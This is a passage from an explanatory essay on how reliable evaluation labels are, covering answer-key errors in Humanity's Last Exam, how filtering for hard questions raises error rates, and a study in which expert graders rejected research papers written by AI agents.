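Even answer keys written by experts can contain many errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 questions that subject experts wrote to be very hard for AI models. The research organisation FutureHouse audited the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about half, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, later estimated the error rate at 18% in its own check.

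According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the benchmark's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The search for hard questions probably raised the share of wrong answers. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 proposed questions, and the creators keep only questions where the AI models' answers don't match the key. If the models correctly answer 90% of the 950 sound questions, 95 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too, because a correct answer won't match the key. The error rate rises from 5% to about 34%.

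The same thing could happen to step labels if a developer keeps only the steps on which a grader and its human annotators disagree. Many of those disagreements will come from the annotators' mistakes.

FutureHouse used the scientific literature as its standard, and its own AI agent searched that literature with help from outside experts. The literature is a good source for known facts, much as guidelines are in medicine, though the agent could misread a paper and the paper could be wrong. An experiment is a stronger test, but while some chemistry questions take an afternoon in a laboratory, some biology questions take months and require equipment that only a few groups have.

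### Two research papers that their graders rejected

Research also requires judgements that no answer key covers, such as whether a few experiments are enough to support a conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

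Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, run hundreds of experiments and repaired most of their own technical problems. But one agent tried only a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from a model's internal signals. When these failed, it concluded that no internal signal would work, which Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called "a huge leap".

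Rerunning the experiments would not expose that mistake, because each experiment could be correct. Someone would have to find a signal that worked, and a single one would refute the agent's conclusion. Rerunning would help with other steps, such as when a repeat on a second model seemed to overturn the same agent's result, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Execution can therefore be used to label claims about what an experiment found, but a person still has to judge what follows from those findings.

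AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. One objected that the failure of six hand-made statistics did not show that the general approach was useless. However, it listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. Similarly, testing a step grader only on wrong steps cannot show whether it recognises correct steps or rejects every step.

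The human graders were not independent either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. However, they were unusually well qualified, and a second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar failings. Two questions are too few to show how AI agents do on research in general.

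Anonymous reviewers would remove some of this bias but would judge less carefully. NeurIPS, the conference that received the original papers, has twice had separate committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review.

Other researchers can later repeat the experiments to check whether the results hold. That takes hours for some work in machine learning and years for a long-term study in biology. People may learn whether a result was valuable only after they have tried to build on it, and by then the model that needed the label is probably out of use.
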